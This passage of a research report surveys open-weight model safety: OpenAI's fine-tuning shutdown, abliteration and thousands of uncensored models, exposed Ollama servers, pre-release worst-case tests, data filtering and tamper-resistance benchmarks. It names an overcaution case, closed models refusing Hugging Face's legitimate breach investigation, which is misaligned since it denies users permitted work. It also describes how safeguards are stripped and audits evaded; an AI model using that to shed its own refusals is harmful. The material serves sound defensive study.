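Repeating the audit could improve detection. Egler and colleagues had another agent review the results of ten audits before giving its own score. Using only the dataset and questions to the models, this arrangement detected 49.4% of the attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. The absence of false alarms is less impressive because the test included few harmless models. Running ten audits also costs more, and the researchers already name cost as an obstacle to using the agent in practice.

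The agent still misses many attacks, and an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, someone who submitted three malicious jobs would have an 82% chance of getting at least one through. Providers therefore need to track accounts with earlier flags, even though most first flags would be mistakes. The researchers failed to distract the agent but expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed. They do not consider the agent ready for production.

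### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is unlikely to need such an agent for self-serve fine-tuning much longer, because it told developers on 7 May 2026 that it was winding the service down. The table combines the schedule in OpenAI's *Deprecations* with the shutdown dates OpenAI later added for the main models customers could fine-tune.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
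| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer create training jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini shut down |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer create training jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions shut down, along with the models that customers fine-tuned from them |

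A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will have about a week to use the model, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity after the shutdown, so the service effectively ends well before January.

OpenAI gave commercial and technical reasons for ending self-serve fine-tuning, none of which concerned safety. In an email to developers, quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, the company said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. It added that prompting had become cheaper and faster, so it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". Customers on the company's forum guessed at other reasons. One, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, thought that OpenAI might want to save money, and another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*,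 suspected a shortage of computing power.

Three months earlier, Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) had argued nearly the opposite, that prompting and retrieval are powerful but do not change a model's behaviour, so businesses need fine-tuning. Each company's argument suited what it was selling at the time, but both could be right about different customers. A shop that wants product descriptions in a fixed format can probably manage with a prompt, while a hospital that needs a small, cheap model to sort thousands of notes an hour may need fine-tuning.

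### Where customers may go

Customers who still want to fine-tune an OpenAI model can do so through Microsoft for a while. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's blog, davevoutila (2026) invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data over. Existing customers could train GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026 and use the results until 31 March 2027. For GPT-4.1, Microsoft promised to allow training until it retires the base model and to keep fine-tuned versions running for a year after that. On 16 April, Microsoft (2026) made o4-mini cheaper to train and available in more regions, six days before OpenAI announced that it would shut the model down. According to Sawers, Google offers fine-tuning of its Gemini models, and Amazon offers it for Anthropic's Claude.

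Others may turn to open-weight models. They cannot take a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with them, but they can usually reuse the training data. The veterinary practice could submit its 3,000 replies to a hosted training service, which supplies the computers and fine-tunes an open-weight model for the customer. Microsoft runs such a service, and the models it can fine-tune include Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

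A hosted service can make all the checks that OpenAI makes, because it receives the training data, runs the training and knows who is paying. Whether such services make fewer checks in practice can only be inferred. Microsoft mentions only OpenAI models when it describes its safety evaluation, which suggests, but does not establish, that the open-weight models on its list don't go through the same tests. Other services may be stricter or more lax. If a service lets the customer download the finished weights, its control ends at that point. A customer who trains on its own hardware avoids outside checks.

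It is also uncertain how many customers will make this move. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss, who works for a company that sells AI monitoring tools, as saying that a few specialised firms train models more than ever, while most others improve the prompts and software around a model they leave unchanged. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for that second approach, so neither is disinterested, but their account agrees with OpenAI's statement about falling demand. If it is correct, most of OpenAI's fine-tuning customers will return to prompting and remain under the provider's controls.

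The customers who do move to open weights will probably be those who depend most on fine-tuning, such as firms with unusual data or very large volumes of work. Most of them will be honest, and the most likely harm is that their models will accidentally lose refusals, with no provider running tests to detect the loss. The end of OpenAI's service probably changes little for people who intend misuse, because they can already download models that others have altered.

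## Released weights and the models altered after release

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, began serving its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Before publishing the weights, the company could log what people asked the model, ban a customer or change the model for everyone at once. It can still do this on its own service, but it has no such control over downloaded copies. People who download an open-weight model can also alter it and share the result, and by 2026 they had published thousands of altered models.

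### What a developer gives up

A provider that logs requests might notice the same day that a customer is asking for malware. The developer of a downloaded model usually hears about misuse, if at all, from researchers, journalists or the police. The Combating Terrorism Center points out that prosecutions reflect what somebody did months or years earlier and include only the cases that led to a charge.

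The developer also cannot ban anyone, and its rules and filters affect only people who choose to follow or install them. Meta's policy for Llama 3.1 forbids harmful and illegal uses, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). When Reuters asked Meta about misuse of its open models, the company mentioned the protection tools it offers people who build on Llama, according to a Reuters report that Newsmax carried in January 2026.

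If researchers discover a year after release that a model gives dangerous help with a task nobody had tested, the developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who wants the dangerous help can keep using the original weights. The developer therefore has to judge before release what people might do with the model, including with methods nobody has invented yet. If it is unsure, it can delay the release, since it cannot reverse it once the weights are public.

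Testing only the original version of a model would miss part of this risk, because some people will use an altered one. A person close to Meta told the *Financial Times* that the company holds back models it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations (republished in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). But the Combating Terrorism Center's article notes that no major developer of open-weight models has publicly shown whether its newest releases withstand the removal of their safeguards.

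The permanence of a release also benefits honest users. A business that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI will lose its model in January 2027, while one that downloaded weights can run them for as long as it likes. Downloaded weights also let a business keep working if a provider's safeguards wrongly block it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models. Hugging Face's Yacine Jernite told CBS News that the models refused because they misidentified the investigation as an attack. The company used Chinese open-weight models instead.

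### What tampering does to a model

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, but some people remove them on purpose. The best-known technique, abliteration, edits the weights directly and needs no new training text. It cancels patterns left by safety training that help the model identify harmful requests, but keeps most of what the model learned in its original training.

Removing the safeguards from a released model no longer takes much expertise. *Financial Times* journalists used a freely available tool to remove them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. In tests of altered models that the journalists ran with Alice, an AI security company, a version of Google's Gemma 3 generated code to steal credit card details and answered a question about using a poisonous gas in a crowd.

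*Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) describes a larger test by Alice, a company Orr co-founded. Alice altered six models and gave each 110 dangerous requests. The altered versions complied with 96–100% of them, and one model went from refusing every request to complying with every one. Orr concludes that stronger safety training does not make a model more resistant to abliteration. A test of six models with one tool is limited evidence for such a general claim, and Alice has a commercial interest because it sells safety evaluations. However, the result is what one would expect if refusals are as shallow as Qi and colleagues found.

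Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, has tested more models. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that all 13 of the altered models failed the non-profit's test of 627 requests. That result alone is not very informative, because one complete answer about a mass-casualty subject is enough to fail, and about three in five of all the models tested failed. The scores are more informative, with Llama 3.1 8B falling from 97 out of 100 before abliteration to about 3 afterwards.

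Unaltered models also give some help to people who lie about who they are. In the same test, users who said they were terrorists received a usable answer in just under 2% of cases, compared with 16.9% for users who claimed to be safety researchers. Users of altered models do not need to lie. In an earlier pilot, which the organisation described in the Combating Terrorism Center's journal, two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

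These tests measure whether a model provides what the user asked for. CBS News notes that they do not establish whether a person could act on the answers. The answers may be wrong, and abliteration can make a model less competent. The Combating Terrorism Center's article describes abliteration as uncertain for the largest models.

Tech Against Terrorism found that altered versions of a popular model are usually online less than three days after its release, and it found one advertised within a day. A developer that discovers a serious fault in the first week is therefore probably too late to prevent people from sharing altered copies.

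### How many altered models there are

Published counts of altered models range from about 3,500 to 29,000, largely because they measure different things. The easiest way to count them is to search Hugging Face for the labels that uploaders attach to their models. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, gives the number of abliterated models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a July figure covering three labels that all indicate missing safeguards.

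*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) mapped the links between models and their training datasets instead of relying on labels. It started from a small set whose status was known and used software to infer the status of the rest. This method can identify a model whose page never mentions safeguards, such as one trained on data from which someone had deleted the refusals, but it can also misclassify models.

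| Source | Date of count | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | August 2025 | Models inferred to be uncensored | Over 11,000 |
| The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with one tool, according to its maker | Over 3,500 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Hugging Face models with any of three labels | Over 6,500 |
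| CBS News | Late September 2026 | Hugging Face repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards | Over 29,000 |

The September figure, from Tech Against Terrorism, counts repositories, the pages where uploaders store their files. One altered model can occupy several repositories, because people re-upload it in compressed form or merge it with other models. The organisation also counted anything advertised as lacking safeguards, whatever its label. The last two rows therefore do not show that the number of altered models more than quadrupled over the summer.

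NPR's report contains the only comparison over time that uses a single definition. Hugging Face had about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and ten times as many by May 2026. Some of this growth may reflect the popularity of abliteration rather than of altered models in general, since the method dates only from 2024 and people had removed safeguards in other ways before then.

NPR also cites a finding by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, that abliterated models now outnumber those altered by other methods on Hugging Face. This is hard to reconcile with the September total unless many repositories are duplicates or many abliterated models lack the label. None of these figures is precise enough to show how fast the problem is growing. Tech Against Terrorism has urged governments to track the distribution of altered models, which would at least produce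 figures that can be compared over time.

Altered models are still a small minority, but there are enough of them for anyone looking for one to find it. The 11,000 found in 2025 would be a little over 1% of the roughly 835,000 models that *Efficiency vs. Alignment* reported on Hugging Face that year.

### Downloads and harmful users

The maker of the tool in the *Financial Times* report said that people had downloaded models created with it 13 million times, or about 3,700 times per model. Even if his figure is accurate, it does not mean that 13 million people have an altered model or that they intend harm. One person may download several versions to find one that runs well on their computer, and an automated system may download the same file repeatedly. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* (2026) notes that people can download most models on Hugging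 Face without an account, so nobody can reliably estimate the number of users from the number of downloads.

Downloads can also understate use. Someone can copy a file privately or put one copy on a server that thousands of people use.

People want altered models for many reasons. Security researchers use them to imitate attackers, and police may use them to simulate a terrorist plot. Several people on X said they had used them to generate pornography. NPR describes more worrying anecdotes. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched a bombing with an "uncensored" model, and a cybercrime forum user who wanted a model for scam calls was recommended a tool that removes safeguards.

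Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot. Its tracker lists more than 30 real plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI served as an assistant, but it covers AI tools in general, not just these models. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a model running on someone's laptop leaves no record with a provider.

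### Models left open to the internet

Many people run open-weight models with Ollama, a program that normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on. Owners can change this setting to let other machines connect, but unless they also set a password, strangers can use the model too. In January 2026 two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, published the results of 293 days of scanning for such computers. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 of them in 130 countries.

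Far fewer computers were available at any one time. The scans found 36% of the computers, or about 63,000, only once. About 23,000 appeared persistently and accounted for most of the activity. About 5,000 were highly capable and were online 87% of the time on average.

More than 48% of the computers advertised tool calling, which lets a model request actions from other software, such as running code or opening a file. SentinelOne considers this the most serious risk when the computer also lacks access controls. The figure is based on the abilities each computer reported, so it does not measure how many owners had connected the model to anything important.

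According to the Reuters report, researchers could read the system prompts, the standing instructions for a model's behavior, of roughly a quarter of the models they observed. They judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harmful activity, which amounts to about 1.9% of all the models observed. The true share could be higher or lower, because the models with visible prompts may not be typical.

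In a separate, narrower measure, SentinelOne also found at least 201 computers with standard prompts that explicitly told the model to ignore its safeguards. Neither figure measures the number of altered models, because a prompt doesn't change the weights and an abliterated model needs no special prompt to comply.

The owners of the exposed computers are among the most likely victims. A stranger can use a computer to generate spam while the owner pays for the electricity, and may be able to read the owner's documents if the model can search them. Traffic from a home connection also looks more trustworthy to other websites than traffic from a data centre. SentinelOne could not classify the network for 16–19% of the computers, depending on the method, which makes their owners harder to find and warn. Both companies sell security services and so have a commercial motive, but that is not a reason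 to dismiss a count of computers that answered a scan.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Removing a model's safeguards does not add to its abilities, so the danger depends on how capable the original was. The best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to NPR's summary of the *International AI Safety Report*. The *Financial Times* gives a historical range of six to 12 months, and Tech Against Terrorism describes some altered models as only months behind. In November 2026, George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, called open-weight models "almost as good" as the leading closed ones, but his company profits when customers worry about attackers.

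In the summer, Kimi K3 was still far behind the most capable American systems at hacking. When British and American government institutes tested the version that Moonshot served to customers, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the American systems, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's article. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, so removing them might make little difference to that kind of misuse.

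Defenders can use the lag between closed and open-weight models to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos model had identified vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. If open-weight models followed after six to 12 months, one with similar skill would arrive between October 2026 and April 2027. Software companies with access to the closed model would have until then to find and fix flaws. Kimi K3's result suggests that open-weight models could take longer to catch up in hacking, although one model's result is weak evidence about later models.

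A person with an ordinary computer is further behind than these comparisons suggest. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for home hardware, while the most common models in the SentinelOne study had 8 to 14 billion. But size does not prevent tampering. The Combating Terrorism Center's article mentions a demonstration of it on the earlier Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. It also mentions a 70-billion-weight model whose refusal rate fell to roughly 1% after less than $200 of further training.

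Users who lack the hardware to run a model can also pay someone else to run it. SC Media reported in September 2026 that a start-up was selling online access to altered versions of open-weight models. The company wants to help defenders imitate attackers, and it lets customers set their own limits through a moderation layer, but it had not yet introduced robust identity checks. Like any hosting company, it could still log requests and ban users.

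### What hosting platforms forbid and remove

A hosting platform can still restrict new downloads after a developer has lost control of its model. On first reading, Hugging Face's rules seem to exclude many altered models. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party summary, uploaders must take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that others will use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas also quotes the company's provisions on malicious code and unauthorised access to computers. Hugging Face can remove content that breaks the policy and suspend the account responsible.

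Someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals increases a risk they are supposed to reduce under the policy. But Hugging Face does not treat every altered model as a violation. Jernite told CBS News that research shows "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful", since refusals can also block helpful work. Stokel-Walker reports that the company removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many other altered models stayed up.

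Judging a model by its stated purpose protects researchers who have a good reason to use it. However, two models with nearly the same abilities can then be treated differently because one has a more incriminating description. Testing each model's behaviour would be more consistent, but it would flag models used by security researchers as well as those used by criminals.

GitHub, which hosts software, also considers a project's purpose. Its policy *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* prohibits projects that promote the use of language models to create child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub examines each project in context, including how its makers configure and market it. The company told the *Financial Times* that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks, but allows code that someone could use to develop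 malware, because such code has educational value. A general tool for removing refusals is not designed for any one prohibited use, which may be why GitHub continued to host the tool the journalists used.

Platforms have milder options than removal. In an older account of its moderation, Hugging Face listed making a flagged model less visible, asking the uploader to make it private, and restricting who may download it. Users can report a model, but according to Hugging Face's *Moderation* guide, doing so opens a public discussion, which might discourage someone from reporting a criminal.

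Tech Against Terrorism wants platforms to keep altered models that fail an independent test out of search results and to verify the identity of anyone who downloads one. Jernite, of Hugging Face, objects that some of the organisation's recommendations are incompatible with open research. Irene Solaiman, who directs public policy at Hugging Face, says the platform has to be permissive towards contributors. Clubic notes that checks on who may publish would make it harder for independent researchers and hobbyists to take part.

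A rule that only one platform adopts may just move the models elsewhere. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models that recreated the likeness of real people, after pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised an archive and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Civitai had announced the ban in advance, which gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models. Removing them without notice would have made the archive harder to assemble, but people who had already downloaded the models could still have shared them.

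## How far released weights can be protected

A developer cannot recall released weights, so any protection has to be in place before release. The developer can test how dangerous an altered copy might become and use the result to decide whether to publish. It can also leave dangerous material out of the training text, or train the model to keep refusing after someone tampers with it. No one has yet shown that any of these measures can stop a skilled person with suitable data. Leaving material out seems to have hindered tampering the most, although researchers disagree about how much.

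### Testing the worst case before release

Developers have usually estimated an open-weight model's potential for harm from how often it refuses unsafe requests, which describes only the version they publish. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI instead tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before the company released it in August 2025. They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods to produce three versions, none of which the company published: one that refused almost nothing, one trained further in biology and one trained further in hacking.

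According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to the level the company calls High, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. A model rated High in biology gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the published version is a poor guide to what an altered one can do. On long written questions about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the experts' score of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The main comparison was with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. The altered gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one of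 four internal tests and worse on the other three. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biotechnology risks, the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a leading open-weight model.

Further training in hacking made little difference. The original model had never refused these exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. In five simulated computer networks, no model ever succeeded without hints from the researchers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, and the company released it.

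### Why the verdict can expire

The finding that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 was reassuring only because OpenAI had placed o3 below High. The month before, the company had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Comparing gpt-oss with ChatGPT Agent would have been more useful, because it would have shown how far gpt-oss was from a model that had reached the threshold.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking without giving those models the same additional training, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, which strengthens the conclusion that its release added little risk. But it also means the study did not establish how dangerous open-weight models already were.

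The result also depends on when the comparison is made. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for the SecureBio tests, so the set of competitors changed even within one study. If a rival publishes a stronger model the week before a release, the additional risk from that release falls, although the model itself is no safer. Suppose ten developers, one after another, publish a model that scores three points higher than the best one available. Each can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they have raised the best score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to also consider the absolute level of risk.

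The hacking result is probably the most outdated. In government hacking tests in 2026, Kimi K3 got more than halfway through a long attack. Those tests used different exercises, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a developer could no longer assume that open-weight models fail at such attacks.

The OpenAI study also gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. It acknowledges that its training data was fairly small, its tools were simple, and it did not try to teach the model the biology that OpenAI had filtered out. The company had an obvious interest in being able to release its model, although it brought in SecureBio and published enough detail for others to criticise the work.

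Few developers seem to have followed its example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Their paper first appeared in 2025 and does not cover the 2026 releases, but the Combating Terrorism Center later found that no major developer had shown whether its newest models withstand the removal of their safeguards, which suggests that little has changed. The government tests of Kimi K3 are only a partial exception, because they did not use an altered copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats testing under malicious fine-tuning as necessary for assessing the worst case. Some developers may run such tests privately, but then outsiders cannot check the results.

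### Leaving dangerous material out

OpenAI had also reduced the amount of biology in gpt-oss's training text, cutting several datasets by about half, but this had no clear effect. gpt-oss did about as well on biology as one would expect from a comparison with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data was not cut in this way. Halving a dataset may leave most of its facts somewhere in the remaining text.

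O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried a much more thorough filter in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, to compare the effects of different training data. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two specialist biology terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a second program, which assessed them in context and put the harmless ones back. The full two-step process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

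The researchers measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about harmless biology related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and ran a separate test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives.

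The filtered models did no better than chance in that separate test. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense, and school and college biology. The researchers left virology and medical genetics out of these checks because the subjects overlap heavily with the material they were trying to remove. The study therefore shows that filtering did not harm unrelated abilities, but not that a virologist would find the filtered model as useful as the original.

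The filter's main advantage was that it made the models resistant to later training on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 updates of their weights, on about 300 million tokens of biology text, which was more than ten times what models protected only by methods applied after the original training could resist. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text did not restore the missing knowledge at all, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful requests. This is a considerable benefit for a well-intentioned veterinary practice, because fine-tuning a filtered model on old letters to clients cannot accidentally restore the missing knowledge of weapons.

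### What a filtered model can still do

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if somebody puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each question with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. A search tool or a document store could supply the same text. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper may not gain much from a model that repeats it. That is fair for a single fact, but a capable model might also explain the paper or combine it with others.

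Adding circuit breaking largely stopped the models from using the supplied text, and the two defences together worked best across the range of attacks. But no combination of defences resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing information.

The ability to use supplied text could be convenient in a closed model. The provider could train one filtered model and give only trusted researchers access to a library of restricted papers. The developer of an open-weight model cannot limit access this way because it does not control what people put in the prompt.

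Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other teams found that models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to provoke, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model needs no rare facts to insult someone or go along with a bad request. For example, a filter for weapons knowledge would not have prevented the threats from Rizzotto's microwave.

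The team also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training text. This gave no convincing additional protection and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject. The researchers think the false documents may have familiarised the models with the topic enough to make them better at guessing.

### What it costs to restore the knowledge

Ten thousand updates is many more than earlier defences withstood, but an attacker could run far more. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run the first hundred updates could almost certainly run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data, and mention that the biology, chemistry and hacking datasets they drew on, together with the test questions, cost over $200,000 to make.

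Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter costs less than $100 in computing, assuming suitable data is available. The protection therefore depends on that data staying scarce. If somebody posted a good dataset online, the protection would disappear for everyone at once, much as a single altered model now saves thousands of people from having to alter their own.

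Maiwald and colleagues tested the same idea on protein language models, biology research tools that learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but had almost no effect on others. The gap was wider in larger models. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability. This cost more for larger models, but no more than about $80 even for the largest, which had 3 billion weights. The trend with size is encouraging for developers of large models, although the models tested were tiny compared with those behind commercial chatbots.

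Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They retested the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that most of the filtered model's apparent resistance could disappear, or even reverse, when they expressed the same models in a mathematically equivalent form. They conclude that a model shown to lack some information may still learn it quickly.

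This is a good argument against treating a filter as a guarantee, but weaker evidence that filtering has no benefit. The retests were short, and the researchers ran each one only three times. The filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the questions used in training, but on new questions it scored 54%, compared with the unfiltered model's 60%. That gap may be due to chance, or it may mean that the filtered model had memorised answers without learning the subject equally well. Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs. Longer tests by another team would help settle this.

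Another method might achieve some of the same effect without discarding training text. During training, the developer steers dangerous knowledge into a small part of the model, then removes that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues note that one training run then produces two models, a full version for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. A developer that wants to sell a capable model to research hospitals may prefer this to filtering the text, which leaves every customer with the same gaps.

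### Training that resists tampering

Filtering requires the developer to train a model from the beginning, which is expensive. A cheaper approach is to take a finished model and train it further so that later tampering has less effect. Some methods do this by rehearsing an attack. Booster, for example, adds a term to the ordinary safety-training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\bigl[h(\theta) - h(\theta')\bigr]$$

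Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, and $\theta'$ denotes the weights after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning. The model's loss on harmful answers, $h$, falls as the model gets better at producing them. The expression in brackets is what an attacker would gain from the simulated step, and $\lambda$ sets how much importance the developer gives it. If one step would reduce $h$ from 3.0 to 2.4, the attacker would gain 0.6, and the developer trains the model to make this number smaller. The formula covers only one step, but a real attacker can take hundreds.

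A better-known method, TAR, also simulates attacks and adjusts the model so that its safeguards survive them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, describes it as the first method to withstand the kind of adversarial testing its developers considered. Unlearning, a related approach, tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that unlearning has tended to hide knowledge instead of removing it, and that very little fine-tuning on unrelated material has been enough to defeat leading methods.

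### TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these defences under the same conditions. It tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against nine threats. Two were harmless fine-tuning of the kind a customer might do by accident, six were fine-tuning on harmful material, and one manipulated the model's internal states while it was running. For each model and fine-tuning threat, the researchers searched for the version of the threat that did the most damage.

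They scored the answers from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied with a harmful request and how specific and convincing its answer was. They also excluded any attack that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than 10% of its original value. A model that began with 45% of the answers right had to keep at least 40.5%. Without this limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B would agree to almost anything, but its score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%, so it would be little help to a criminal.

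Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored from 0.86 to 0.90. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had published with added defences. The table compares the undefended model with TAR and CRL, which trains a model to represent harmful requests in a way that makes detailed answers harder to produce.

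| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Worst-case harmfulness after tampering | General-knowledge accuracy before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No additional defence | 0.88 | About 0.45 |
| CRL | 0.87 | About 0.45 |
| TAR | 0.76 | 0.18 |

TAR reduced the worst case by 0.12 but left the model with less than half of its original accuracy. Some of that loss came from formatting, because the model often wrote out an answer when the test required a letter. Under a more lenient grader it scored 0.24, but random guessing scores about 0.10 on this test, so the loss was still severe and few businesses would choose this model over the original.

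The TAR model partly resisted tampering. After malicious attacks, it refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. A second automatic grader scored its average harmfulness after these attacks at 0.41, compared with 0.76 without the defence. The average may matter for an attacker with little time, but the worst case is a better guide for a patient attacker, who can keep trying until something works.

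Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safeguards. After training on ordinary passages from books, the undefended Llama model averaged 0.35 for harmfulness, while the CRL version averaged 0.26. Under malicious attacks, both scored 0.85. CRL may still be worth adding because honest customers would accidentally remove fewer refusals, even though it does almost nothing against deliberate misuse.

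The smallest models got lower scores after tampering, though not because they were safer. The base version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights refused about as often as the version with 8 billion, but its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

Larger models were no more resistant. In a preliminary experiment with one type of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its 8-billion-weight relative, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83. With a second type, which the researchers tried only on Qwen, the larger model scored 0.88 and the smaller one 0.89. Hossain and colleagues tested only two large models, with one or two attacks each, and list this as a limitation. They also studied only defences that make a model refuse, so their results do not show how well filtering works.

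### Why defences do worse in other people's tests

Developers of a defence have usually reported much better results than those who later tried to break it. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of updates, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred. It is natural for developers to test a defence against the attacks they had in mind when they designed it, so the gap need not involve dishonesty.

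TamperBench shows how testing a defence only against a weak attack can make it look like a solution. The researchers ran a deliberately weak attack, with little training and mostly harmless data, against models protected by Booster. They report that adjusting Booster's settings to suit this attack lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the harmfulness score was still at least 0.82 with every version of Booster they tried.

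Such results are hard to compare because defences are tested in different ways. Hossain and colleagues compared the original tests of four well-known defences and found that none of the six safety and ability tests they listed was used for more than two of the defences. A defence can appear strong on a test that happens to suit it, or can reduce harmful answers mainly by making the model worse overall.

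Outside tests can also make a defence look worse than it is. When Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models, two of the defences reduced general-knowledge accuracy on the Llama models to below 0.10. For one of these, ordinary training on the same data did similar damage, so the data or the settings may be at fault rather than the defence. Another had not been designed to keep a model useful before further fine-tuning, and the original study had not measured that. A defence's developers should therefore have a chance to supply their best version before others attack it.

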